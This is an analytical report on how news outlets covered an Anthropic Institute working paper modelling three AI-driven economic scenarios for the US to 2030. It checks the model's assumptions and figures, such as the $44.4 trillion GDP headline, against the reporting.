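# How the press reported the Anthropic Institute's economic scenarios for AI

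## What Anthropic published in September 2026

On 9 September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company Anthropic, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper on what AI might do to growth, wages and jobs in the United States by 2030. It also released a public web tool, the scenario explorer, and the results of a survey of 10,980 US adults. The paper describes three scenarios. In the mildest, AI barely shows up in the national statistics. In the most drastic, output grows by 15 percent a year and nearly one in five people in office, sales, professional and management work is unemployed. American outlets reported the figures within a day or so. Outlets in Russia, China, Japan and South Asia followed, and some of them called the scenarios a "forecast".

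### The Institute and the authors

Anthropic makes the Claude family of AI models. Its co-founder Jack Clark leads the Institute, which Anthropic formed from three existing research teams: one that stress-tests the company's models, one that studies how people use them, and one that tracks their effect on jobs and the economy. The Institute aims to publish information that only the builders of frontier AI have. In the research agenda of 7 May, Anthropic (2026) listed the spread of AI through the economy as the first of four areas of work and said the Institute would shape the company's decisions.

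The paper has five authors. Anton Korinek is on leave from the University of Virginia to study how AI could change economic activity. Charles "Chad" Jones, a growth economist, is on leave from Stanford. He also co-leads an advisory group on productivity and jobs for the US central bank, according to *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, an article from SIEPR, his research institute at Stanford. The others are Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, and Szymon Sacher and Tess Cotter, who designed the survey.

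According to a note on the paper's first page, the views are the authors' and do not necessarily represent those of Anthropic or the Institute. The note also discloses that they used Claude as a research and writing assistant. The distinction between the authors and the company is less clear on Anthropic's web pages. In the text of the explorer, *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic credits the model to "Anthropic's Economics team", thanks Clark for direction throughout, and promises that the model will inform the policy ideas the company proposes. Its *Economic Research* page also lists the release as the team's work. So a journalist who wrote "Anthropic's model" could cite Anthropic's web pages for support, but not the paper.

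### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen, with or without a probability attached. A scenario is a path worked out from stated assumptions, with no claim about how likely those assumptions are. Korinek and colleagues write, "The scenarios are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them". In their conclusion, they say that nobody can yet rule out any of the three.

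The authors chose the three scenarios to match views already in print. The spread between them therefore mostly reflects how far other people disagree, and the middle scenario is not a best guess with a low and a high estimate on either side. The modest scenario is close to an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu and to figures from the OECD. The substantial one matches what banks and consultancies were projecting in 2023. The extreme one goes well beyond those and resembles the literature on AI that can do most of what people do, including the "AI 2027" narrative.

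Reporters who spoke to the authors or read the release closely understood that Anthropic was not saying which future was likelier. Nolan (2026) told Fortune's readers this in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), McCrory described the exercise as an aid to planning and said that "we have agency over which future is likely to materialize". Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how fast AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains are rising.

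The explorer, which Anthropic labels version 1.0, has its own disclaimer near the bottom of the page. In it, Anthropic calls the model "a stark simplification of a complex reality", lists several things the model leaves out, including policy responses and catastrophic risks, and warns that "actual outcomes may differ materially".

### How the model works

Most of the percentages in the paper are differences between an economy with AI and the no-AI path, an imagined United States in which AI never arrives and output grows by 2 percent a year. Rising productivity accounts for 1.67 points of that growth and a growing labor force for 0.33.

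In the model, every job is a bundle of tasks. In Anthropic's example of a nurse, AI cannot bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions, which economists call augmentation. It may also chart a patient's vital signs with no nurse involved, which is automation, or create new work, such as checking how well an AI system triages patients. Each task happens many times a day across the country, and AI spreads through those instances one by one, so one office may review a contract with AI while the office next door does it by hand.

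The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers are people in management, professional, sales and office occupations, who make up 62.4 percent of US employment. The explorer calls them "knowledge workers", but the group extends well beyond programmers and analysts to include teachers, sales staff and healthcare practitioners. The second group is everyone else (builders, drivers, cooks, cleaners, factory workers), and the model assumes that AI does not affect their tasks. The division is rough. The explorer gives nursing as a job that a displaced programmer might move into, but registered nurses count as cognitive workers under the official occupational categories that the paper follows.

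In the scenarios, AI makes some cognitive tasks cheaper, and the economy produces more. Where AI does a task outright, the money that used to go to wages goes to whoever owns the computers. Employers then need fewer cognitive workers for a given amount of output. They need more workers of other kinds, because the tasks complement one another. In the explorer's example, faster design and permitting can lead to more construction projects and so more work for builders. Displaced cognitive workers have to look for these other jobs, where employers are slower to hire them, and they count as unemployed while they look.

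How the damage divides between lost jobs and lower pay depends on wage rigidity, meaning how slowly cognitive workers' pay falls when demand for them drops. If pay falls slowly, employers lay off more people. The paper assumes that half of the gap between actual pay and the pay that would keep everyone employed closes each year, but acknowledges that economists have no agreed value for this rate.

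Eighteen outside economists, including Acemoglu, David Autor and David Romer, commented on a draft. Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Their comments led to two changes, which allow returns to capital to rise and the two groups' wages to diverge. Anthropic also lists the objections that remain open. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. This is probably the most awkward objection, since cognitive employment falls in all three scenarios. None of them includes the possibility that cheaper legal or software work will create more jobs for lawyers and programmers than it removes.

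### What goes in

Five settings describe AI in each scenario. These are their values at the start of 2030.

| Setting | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected: share of all the economy's tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use: how often people actually use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task: rise in productivity where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
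| Share automated: AI does the task outright instead of helping a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New cognitive tasks for people, per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

Multiplying the first two rows of the table gives the share of the economy's work that AI does or assists. In the substantial scenario, AI can reach 30 percent of tasks and people use it for 40 percent of those, so the share is 12 percent. It is 4 percent in the modest scenario and 30 percent in the extreme one. The estimates for mid-2026 are that AI could reach 14 percent of tasks and that people used it for 10 percent of those, which gives a share of 1.4 percent.

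The phrase "half of knowledge work" is easy to misread because it fits two of the scenarios in different senses. Cognitive work makes up 62.4 percent of the total. In the substantial scenario, AI is capable of about half of that cognitive work, and people use it for roughly a fifth. In the extreme scenario, AI is capable of some 80 percent, and people use it for about half.

The starting values are based on data. Korinek and colleagues took the 14 percent from records of how people use Claude at work. They set the 10 percent below what a Census Bureau survey of firms would suggest, reasoning that firms using AI use it for only some of their work. They label the values for 2030 as assumptions, though a few have some basis in current or past data. About half of the conversations on Claude's chat site already look like automation, which matches the modest scenario, and about three quarters of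 the use through other companies' software does, which matches the substantial one. According to an earlier estimate, the US economy created about one new task for every two it automated between 1987 and 2017, but the zero in the extreme scenario has no comparable basis.

The model also does not explain how AI would get so good. Anthropic tells visitors to the explorer that the extreme scenario would probably require recursively self-improving AI, or AI that builds better AI, but the model does not include this process. The authors write that any gains from it are in effect "hard-coded" into the gain per task. In the model, a richer economy can spend more on research, but by 2030 this adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of productive ideas even in the extreme scenario, which more than one reviewer thought was too little.

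The scenarios also use different settings for how hard it is for a displaced worker to get hired outside their old group and how quickly the growing occupations advertise jobs.

### What comes out

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, % above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| GDP growth over the previous 12 months, % | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
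| Labor share, % of national income | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Unemployment rate, all workers, % | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Unemployment rate, cognitive workers, % | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Cognitive employment, % change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
| Cognitive wage, % from the no-AI path | 0 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Wage in all other occupations, % from the no-AI path | 0 | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |

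"2030" here means January 2030, three and a half years after the mid-2026 starting point. Nearly all the divergence comes after 2027. The 15.4 percent is the rate for the final twelve months, not an average for the period.

The rows use different measures. GDP and wages are gaps from the no-AI path, while cognitive employment is a change since mid-2026. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force that is looking for work, not the share of jobs that disappear. These measures are easy to confuse, and Anthropic does so once. In the explorer's discussion of wages, it describes knowledge workers' pay in the extreme scenario as falling "by more than 10% by 2030". The underlying figure, 11.5 percent, is the gap from what pay would have been if it had kept rising without AI. Since the no-AI path has pay growing 1.67 percent a year, the drop from the mid-2026 level is around 6 percent.

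In the extreme scenario, the labor share (the part of national income that goes to workers) falls from 60 percent to 45, while the economy ends up about a third larger than it would have been without AI. The two changes nearly cancel (0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60), so workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned otherwise, and the owners of capital receive all of the gain. Cognitive workers' total pay ends 31 percent below the no-AI path, and other workers gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose.

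That average result depends heavily on the capital supply elasticity, which is not among the five settings. This elasticity is the percentage by which the stock of machines, buildings and computers grows for each percent rise in what capital earns. The paper uses 3 in every scenario and describes the elasticity as unmeasured. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends 9.7 percent above the no-AI path with an elasticity of 3, but 9.2 percent below it with an elasticity of 1. The explorer's finding that average wages rise in all three scenarios therefore holds only if the economy can add computing capacity fairly easily.

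### The August survey

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed its online panel between 11 and 23 August 2026 and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Korinek and colleagues wanted to measure public beliefs about AI that they could use as inputs to the model. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also estimated how much people would use AI for the tasks it can do, how much time it saves, whether it would work alone or alongside a worker, and how long someone displaced by AI would need to find a job in a new occupation.

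The median answers match different scenarios on different questions. People expect AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, which falls between the substantial and extreme scenarios. They expect people to use it for 40 percent of what it can do, as in the substantial scenario, but only about half of that use to be automation, as in the modest scenario. They expect a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a new job, compared with three in normal times.

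Running the model once for each person who had answered all five questions gave a median result of GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and unemployment of 4.6 percent, very close to the substantial scenario's 8.3 and 4.6 percent. The explorer rounds these up to 10 percent and "around 5%".

Survey respondents gave their beliefs about AI, and the model calculated what those beliefs implied for GDP and unemployment. Nobody asked the respondents to predict either one. The finding is therefore about opinion, and the substantial scenario is no more likely to come true if most people's beliefs about AI imply it.

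The result is imprecise even as a finding about opinion. The explorer shows the full sample of 10,980 beside it, but the calculation uses answers from only 3,259 people, because the pollsters asked part of the sample some of the questions about 2027 instead of 2030, and many others answered "not sure" to at least one question. The middle half of the results ranges from 3 to 19 percent extra GDP. The survey also didn't ask about new tasks or how quickly occupations that are growing advertise jobs. The calculation uses the substantial scenario's values for both, which may account for a little of the match.

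The wording of the question about AI's abilities probably matters more. The survey also asked employed people what share of their working hours goes to tasks that, by 2030, AI will do about as well as they can. The median cognitive worker answered 27 percent, while the eight-task list implied 71 percent for the same workers. On the model's scale, 27 percent of cognitive work is about 17 percent of all tasks, which is less than the modest scenario assumes.

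## The first reports: NPR, Axios and Fortune

NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) and Axios's report came out on 9 September, the day of the release. Nolan's newsletter for Fortune followed a day later. All three are broadly accurate, but they cite different figures for the same scenarios, and only Nolan quotes economists from outside Anthropic.

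| | NPR | Axios | Nolan (Fortune) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios described | Modest and extreme | All three | All three |
| GDP in the extreme scenario | Growth at over seven times the current pace | 32% larger than without AI | Growth of 15% a year |
| Jobs in the extreme scenario | Nearly 14% of workers lose theirs | Unemployment near 12%; white-collar employment down over 20% | No figure |
| People interviewed | Clark, Korinek | Korinek, McCrory | Ara Kharazian of Ramp |
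| Tells readers that the authors do not rank the scenarios by likelihood | Yes | No | Yes |

### NPR

Scott Horsley, NPR's chief economics correspondent, built his report around the scenario explorer. He opens by asking whether AI will "light a fire under the U.S. economy," then says Anthropic has made a tool to help readers find their own answers. He introduces the scenarios after that, as examples of what the tool can produce. This is a good way to present results that depend on the user's assumptions. In under 500 words, Horsley also lists the main assumptions: how capable AI becomes, how quickly people adopt it, whether it supports or replaces workers, and whether displaced workers find something else to do. Member stations such as WNYC in New York and Michigan Public ran the text unchanged.

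Horsley describes only two of the three scenarios. In one, AI raises growth slightly and has little effect on workers. In the other, GDP soars and nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI, a figure that counts displaced people and is not an unemployment rate. He leaves out the substantial scenario, although it is the closest to the survey's median result. The year 2030 appears nowhere in the report, so readers could not tell that the extreme scenario describes an economy little more than three years away.

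The "current pace" of growth in the report appears to be the no-AI path's 2 percent, since the extreme scenario's 15.4 percent is between seven and eight times that. Horsley also writes that the average survey respondent projects a significant boost to economic growth, although the survey had no question about growth.

He writes in his fifth paragraph that the authors "do not offer a prediction of which outcome is more likely". He adds that AI experts usually expect the technology to spread faster than economists do, and he places Jack Clark between the two groups.

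Clark told NPR that AI would keep improving very fast but that getting people to use it would "be more challenging than people think". Korinek similarly said that AI that can do amazing things has no economic effect if nobody uses it. Clark gave no numbers, but his view doesn't fit neatly into any of the three scenarios, because reach and use rise together from one to the next. If AI had the extreme scenario's reach (50 percent of tasks) but the modest scenario's use (20 percent), it would do or assist 10 percent of the economy's work, slightly less than in the substantial scenario. So Clark, who heads the Institute, seems to expect something well short of the extreme scenario, at least by 2030.

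He still had advice for governments in case the extreme scenario came true. Growth on that scale would give them options that are "unimaginable today", he said, and "policymakers should get ready to spend". Horsley explains that faster growth could bring in a lot of tax revenue to support workers hurt by AI. The model leaves out policy responses, so it can't be used to estimate how much. But the owners of capital receive all of the gain in the extreme scenario, which suggests that governments would have to collect most of the extra revenue from them.

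### Axios

Courtenay Brown's report for Axios uses "might" in its headline about AI reshaping the economy, but its first sentence is less careful, referring to "how AI will transform the economy in the next four years". Brown presents the scenarios from modest to extreme. Brown compares the modest one to the effect of the internet and the substantial one to the internet and electricity arriving at once, and describes the extreme one as having no precedent.

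Axios follows the paper's figures most closely of the three reports. For each scenario, it gives the share of tasks AI is used for and the effects on GDP and unemployment. Brown is also the only one of the three reporters to mention that workers collectively earn no more in the extreme scenario than they would without AI. But the report explains the no-AI baseline only for the modest scenario, so someone who skipped to the extreme scenario could take "32% larger" to mean larger than today.

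The passage on the labor share is also confusing. Brown reports that the share falls from 60 percent to 45 in the extreme scenario, and that workers' actual share hit a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter. The 53 percent figure presumably uses a different definition of the labor share from the model's, which starts at 60 percent in mid-2026. A reader who assumes the definitions are the same might conclude that the economy had already gone past the substantial scenario, in which the share is still 56 percent in 2030.

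Brown quoted Korinek and McCrory and nobody from outside Anthropic. McCrory told Axios that the scenarios were "not predetermined", but Brown did not say that the authors attach no probabilities to them. Readers could perhaps infer this from McCrory's remarks about planning. The line that the next year or two could reveal "which path is unfolding" could suggest that the future must be one of the three, but further down Brown explained that the scenarios do not cover every possible future. He listed what they omit: political obstacles such as opposition to data centers, catastrophic risks, recessions and financial turmoil, and robots that could take over physical jobs. Neither NPR nor Fortune gave as full a list.

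Axios also ran a chart of US GDP in dollars along four paths, one for each scenario and one for the no-AI path. The chart credits Anthropic and links to the explorer, and the end values do match the ones there. Anthropic gives GDP in 2030 as $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one, all at 2025 prices. The explorer's text has no dollar figure for the no-AI path, so Axios probably took that line from the interactive graphics or got it from Anthropic directly. (Working back from the other three puts it at about $33.5 trillion.)

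The chart made the results much easier to repeat. Korinek and colleagues present their results as differences from a hypothetical economy, which are hard to explain in a headline. A dollar figure seems to need no such explanation. Later outlets could have copied it from Axios or from the explorer. On 19 October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026), which covered a speech by Clark, gave the $44 trillion figure in its first sentence.

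### Fortune

The full headline of Nolan's newsletter refers to "three wildly different futures for the AI economy—and the future of knowledge work". The newsletter opens with Anthropic's "three very different visions" and, like Axios, presents them from mildest to most extreme. Nolan gives few numbers. The economy grows at twice its normal rate in the substantial scenario and by 15 percent a year in the extreme one, where unemployment rises well above the level of a typical recession.

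Nolan's descriptions follow the explorer's text closely, and some of that text is misleading. She writes that in the substantial scenario AI can do half of all knowledge work but is "not yet used for all of it", which sounds like nearly full use. The explorer adds that most knowledge work still happens without AI. In the extreme scenario, she writes, AI beats people at nearly every knowledge-work task and "does almost all of it autonomously". This misleading description is mostly Anthropic's fault, because the explorer has almost the same sentence. In the model, AI works without a person on 90 percent of the tasks it is used for, but those tasks make up only about half of cognitive work.

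Nolan also repeats the statement in the explorer that growth of 15 percent doubles the economy every four and a half years. With annual compounding, doubling would take about five years. Growth in the model reaches 15 percent only at the very end of the period it covers, so the economy never doubles in that time.

Her main criticism is that the model calculates GDP only from what the economy can supply, regardless of whether anyone can afford to buy it. If many people lose their jobs, they spend less, and other businesses suffer. Korinek and colleagues concede in their list of caveats that the model cannot produce this feedback, in which disruption lowers demand and so makes unemployment worse. The omission matters most in the extreme scenario. Workers' total pay holds up there, but some people lose their income while others get large raises, and all of the additional output has to be bought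 by the owners of capital or go into new investment. A shortage of demand would make both the GDP and unemployment figures for that scenario too optimistic.

Nolan tells her readers that Clark's remarks in the Fortune newsletter come from the NPR interview. In NPR's report, the sentence about tax revenue for displaced workers is Horsley's, and the quotation from Clark is only about policymakers having more options. Nolan attributes the whole argument to Clark. The newsletter also includes Korinek's point about amazing AI that nobody uses, in nearly the same words but without naming him.

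### The outside economists

Horsley and Brown could easily have found outside economists to ask, since the explorer lists those who reviewed the draft. None of the three reports mentions the review. Nolan drew on an essay that one of the reviewers, Ben Moll, had published with another economist, Alex Imas, on 9 September, but she did not tell readers that Moll had commented on the draft. She presented the essay as an answer to the growth that Anthropic describes "in some of its scenarios".

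The sceptics in Fortune's report disagreed much more with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, than with the Anthropic Institute's paper. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, were responding to predictions by people in the AI industry, including Amodei, who had said that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year. They call growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They cite Anthropic's model in support, because it reaches double digits only in its extreme scenario. Their baseline is not far below the 5.4 percent that the substantial scenario reaches by 2030.

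In Nolan's summary, Moll thinks five conditions would have to hold for explosive growth. Automation would have to spread far faster than it ever has, and people would have to keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap. Demand would have to keep up with the new output, and no major cyber incident could wreck trust and investment. AI would also have to start improving itself. The model covers the first two conditions in some form. The speed of adoption is one of its settings, and because tasks complement one another, people spend a smaller share of their money on the ones that AI makes cheaper. The model leaves out weak demand, cyber incidents and AI that improves itself. Moll attributes the industry's optimism to insiders extrapolating from their own part of the economy to the rest of it, as he thinks German industry did during the 2022 gas crisis.

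Moll had also bet on his view in August. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he put up $40,000 and Andrew Ho $200,000 against US output per person growing by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. William MacAskill and two others put up $60,000 on the other side. These stakes favor Moll's side if the chance of such growth is below one in five and MacAskill's if it is above. The extreme scenario would come very close to meeting the condition by January 2030, so the bet is a rough guide to how likely some informed people think such growth is, which the paper does not estimate.

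Nolan interviewed one economist, Ara Kharazian of Ramp, a company that tracks what businesses spend on AI. He told her that, apart from coding agents, AI companies had yet to build a product that makes most white-collar workers meaningfully more productive. Ramp's index showed business adoption rising by just 0.4 percentage points in August, to 56.1 percent. Nolan concluded that the data pointed to "a slower, stranger version of the internet age", which is close to the modest scenario. The index is weak evidence for this because it measures how many businesses pay for AI, while the model depends on how much of their work they do with it. Nolan also reported lower spending per employee among the heaviest spenders, but according to the same newsletter, the price of AI use had fallen by 41 percent since March and companies were using more of it.

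### The July open letter

Nolan presented Anthropic's paper as the kind of analysis that economists had been requesting "for some time". Her evidence was an open letter of 13 July, "We Must Act Now", signed by more than 200 economists, executives and researchers. The signatories she named included the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Daron Acemoglu, and the technology investors Eric Schmidt and Reid Hoffman.

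The Associated Press noted in *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI’s economic impact* (2026) that the letter is four sentences long. The letter warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and that this "could drive" a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build institutions that steer it toward complementing people. Axios reported that the number of signatories was approaching 2,000 within days. Nolan writes that the signatories want guardrails "before AI drives" the transformation, which omits the letter's "could" and implies that they all expect it to happen.

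A paper that works out the consequences of different assumptions about AI is a reasonable response to that letter. But the request came partly from people at Anthropic. According to the organizers' press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Korinek was one of the four economists who organized the letter, and he was already on leave at Anthropic. Clark signed it, as Guggenheim reported in *AI & Tech Brief*, a Washington Post newsletter. So did Anthropic's chief economist, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, Fortune's own report on the letter. Nolan mentions none of this, so her readers would not learn from her article that the paper's lead author had helped organize the letter it seemed to answer.

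Lichtenberg did name Korinek as an organizer, but described him only as a professor at the University of Virginia. He also credited Korinek with the headline's phrase about economists "driving in the fog". The press release attributes the phrase to another organizer, Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation group METR, who later commented on the draft of Anthropic's paper.

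## The $44.4 trillion headline

The technology site Tom's Hardware covered the paper on 14 September, five days after its release, in *Anthropic says AI can boost U.S. GDP by 32%* (Ferreira, 2026). The headline continues with "up to $44.4 trillion in four years" and ends with a claim that the model "predicts" career changes for displaced employees. Both numbers come from Anthropic's extreme scenario, which the headline does not mention. The 32 percent is a gap between two imagined economies in January 2030, but "in four years" suggests growth from today's level.

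### The wording

The headline's "Anthropic says" is fair. Although the paper's first page attributes its views to the authors alone, the explorer on Anthropic's own site displays "+32.4%" beside "$44.4T GDP". But "can boost" leaves out the conditions, and the headline doesn't indicate that the same display gives much lower figures for the other two scenarios.

"Up to" might imply that lower figures exist, or just mean that GDP rises to that level. The model can also produce figures above $44.4 trillion. The extreme scenario assumes that AI reaches 50 percent of all tasks, less than the 62.4 percent the model allows, and a different assumption about capital raises GDP in the same scenario to about $48 trillion.

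Ferreira is more careful in the summary that accompanies the article's link on social media, placing the rise in GDP in "the most extreme scenarios". The summary also says that unemployment "simmers", a mild word for a rate of 11.9 percent, given that the annual US rate peaked at slightly below 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis. Another short description of the article reads, "The tech job market might argue that future has already arrived." Korinek and colleagues are more cautious about the present. They write that AI's effects on the labor market have been fairly muted in the national data so far, which is what one would see either in the modest scenario or at the very start of a more extreme one.

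"Predicts" is the least accurate word in the headline. It introduces the claim that displaced employees "may have to switch to jobs like electrician and nurse", but the model only divides workers into two groups and treats everyone within a group alike. The phrase comes from the explorer, where Anthropic uses it to illustrate what the substantial and extreme scenarios could mean for coders and call center agents, although the paper counts nurses as cognitive workers.

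The model is also a poor guide to how such a switch would go. A displaced worker who finds a job in the other group immediately earns that group's wage, with no penalty for missing skills or experience, so the only difficulty is getting hired. In normal times, a cognitive worker looking for a job in the other group has 17 percent of the search power of someone who already belongs there, and the extreme scenario cuts this to 4 percent. The model does not include training separately, although an electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four years or more, longer than the period the model covers. Few people switch in the milder scenarios. One chart in the explorer, with figures that match the substantial scenario, shows that 1.8 percent of all workers have switched by 2030.

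The headline spread quickly. A day later, *Anthropic Says AI Could Boost US GDP by 32% in Four Years* (Jha, 2026), on the Indian site TechStory, said the model was "predicting" a 32 percent increase "over four years" and called this a forecast. The description of one of the article's images still contains the Tom's Hardware headline. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* handled the figure better, describing the extreme scenario as a stress test in which several aggressive assumptions all come true. In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* specified the extreme scenario in its headline, while The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) ended its headline with "Anthropic model forecasts".

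### What the dollar figure compares

The $44.4 trillion figure is 32.4 percent above the no-AI path, which the chart Brown made for Axios puts at $33.56 trillion in January 2030.

GDP on the no-AI path was $30.98 trillion in January 2026, so reaching $44.4 trillion would be a rise of about 43 percent. That combines 8 percent from four years of ordinary growth at 2 percent a year with the 32 percent gap due to AI (1.083 × 1.324 ≈ 1.43). A headline could have used the 32 percent figure for AI's contribution if it had included the words "than without AI". Jha's "over four years" made an ambiguous phrase wrong, because total growth over that period would be 43 percent.

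"Four years" is a loose description of the period. Korinek and colleagues put the rise in GDP at 40 percent over the three and a half years from mid-2026. But they also write "over four years" when they discuss the modest scenario, so the imprecision isn't only Ferreira's.

The choice of end date matters much more. Under the same assumptions, ending the scenario a year earlier would cut the gap by more than half. The paper's growth rate for 2029, 15.4 percent, is a change in natural logarithms, equal to ordinary growth of 16.6 percent. Working backwards from $44.4 trillion at that rate gives a GDP of about $38.1 trillion in January 2029, only 16 percent above the no-AI path.

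All of these amounts are in 2025 dollars, which the headline leaves out. If prices rose by 2.5 percent a year, the extreme scenario's GDP would be close to $50 trillion in 2030 dollars.

### From 30 percent of tasks to 32 percent of GDP

These two numbers are similar by coincidence. In the extreme scenario, AI does or assists 30 percent of the economy's work (0.5 × 0.6). Where people use it, productivity rises by 123 percent (0.8 in logarithms), and the cost of a task falls to 45 percent of what it was.

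The authors count tasks by the wages that people earned for doing them before AI. Wages make up 60 percent of national income, so 30 percent of tasks accounts for 0.6 × 0.30 = 18 percent of all spending. Multiplying this by the saving on each task gives a first estimate of the rise in total factor productivity, which is the output that the economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.144, or about 15.5 percent

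Whether AI works alone or helps a person makes no difference at this stage, because the cost of the task falls by the same amount either way. The formula gives 0.007 for the modest scenario. The figure for the extreme scenario is 20 times as large because AI handles 7.5 times as many tasks and the logarithmic gain on each is 2.7 times as large.

The exact rise in productivity is 13.4 percent, somewhat less than the estimate. The estimate's formula rests on Hulten's theorem, which is accurate for small changes. The formula treats the 18 percent as fixed, but in the model AI's share of spending shrinks as AI gets cheaper, because the tasks are complements. A law firm that can draft contracts for half the price will order more drafting, but less than twice as much, since each contract still needs a client, a negotiation and a signature. Drafting then takes up a smaller part of the firm's budget,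 so any further saving on it reduces total costs by less.

The paper sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily tasks replace one another, at 0.5. If wages and the return to capital don't change, AI's tasks then fall from 18 percent of spending to about 13 percent by the time the full saving has arrived. Their average share along the way is 15.3 percent, and 0.153 × 0.8 is 0.122. Extra research in a richer economy raises the total slightly to 0.126, or 13.4 percent. In the substantial scenario, where the changes are smaller, the formula gives 0.032 and the exact answer is 0.029.

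If the elasticity were 1, spending shares would stay constant and the formula would be exact. Published estimates lie on both sides of 1, so the choice of 0.5 lowers the productivity gain.

Productivity explains less than half of the 32 percent, and capital explains most of the rest. When AI takes over tasks, companies need more computers, buildings and power, and this demand raises the return on capital. Before subtracting wear and tear, that return rises from 11.5 percent a year to a little over 13 percent, an increase of about 16 percent. With a capital supply elasticity of 3, the capital stock becomes 1.16³ ≈ 1.56 times as large as it would otherwise be. The paper's exact figure is 56.3 percent more.

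A rough calculation shows how the parts combine. Capital receives 40 percent of income without AI and 55 percent in the extreme scenario. If capital is weighted by the average of the two, the additional capital raises output by about 24 percent. Higher unemployment leaves about 8 percent fewer people working, which lowers output by between 4 and 5 percent. Multiplying the three effects (1.134 × 1.24 × 0.955) gives a gain of about 34 percent, close to the paper's 32.4. The paper's tests also suggest that unemployment lowers output by a similar amount. If cognitive workers' pay could fall freely and almost nobody lost their job for long, GDP would end up 36.6 percent above the no-AI path instead of 32.4 percent.

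### How much depends on the supply of capital

Korinek and colleagues reran the substantial and extreme scenarios with different values for the capital supply elasticity, without changing anything about AI. They published the results as percentages. The dollar amounts below apply those percentages to the no-AI path in the Axios chart.

| Capital supply elasticity | 1 | 3 (the paper's choice) | 6 | Infinite |
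|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial: GDP above the no-AI path | 6.4% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Substantial: GDP in January 2030 | $35.7 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $36.6 trillion | $36.9 trillion |
| Extreme: GDP above the no-AI path | 21.3% | 32.4% | 37.2% | 43.3% |
| Extreme: GDP in January 2030 | $40.7 trillion | $44.4 trillion | $46.0 trillion | $48.1 trillion |

An infinite elasticity means investors supply any amount of capital without asking for a higher return. With an elasticity of 1, they respond weakly to higher returns, so more of the rise in demand goes into the price of capital and less into new capital. The two ends of the table differ by $7.4 trillion in the extreme scenario and $1.2 trillion in the substantial one. With an elasticity of 1, the headline figures would have been 21% and $40.7 trillion for the same AI.

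Korinek and colleagues based their elasticity on a 2022 paper by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo. The elasticity in that paper works out at about 6, but it describes an economy that has had decades to adjust, and the paper notes that much of the evidence points to a weaker response. Korinek and colleagues halved it to 3. They acknowledge that this is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but defend it on the grounds that computing capacity takes only a year or two to build and that investors around the world can finance it.

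This defense is reasonable for data centers, but the amount of capital is enormous. In the model, the capital stock without AI is about 3.5 times annual output, or roughly $117 trillion in January 2030. An additional 56.3 percent is $66 trillion, more than two years of current US GDP. The country would have to add nearly all of it in three and a half years, on top of its normal investment, and the sum is about half of everything it would produce in that time. Foreign money could pay for some of this. The model leaves out households' saving decisions and does not divide output between consumption and investment, so it does not test whether the rest is feasible. Even with an elasticity of 1, the economy needs $39 trillion of extra capital. The 32 percent therefore looks too high, even if AI develops exactly as the extreme scenario assumes.

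### Who receives the gain

AI adds $10.9 trillion to annual GDP in the extreme scenario, and almost all of it goes to the owners of capital. Multiplying GDP by the paper's income shares gives labor income of about $20 trillion in 2030 with or without AI, and capital income of $13.4 trillion without AI and $24.3 trillion with it. The paper's exact figures are increases of 0.5 percent for labor and 81.4 percent for capital. Capital income grows this much because there is 56 percent more capital and each unit earns 16 percent more.

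Owners could not spend all of that, because GDP includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. The model sets this cost at 5 percent of the capital stock a year, or $3.3 trillion on $66 trillion of extra capital, which is nearly a third of the headline gain. The true cost would probably be higher, because AI chips become obsolete much faster than buildings do. If foreign investors had financed the expansion, some of the remaining profit would go abroad but still count as US GDP.

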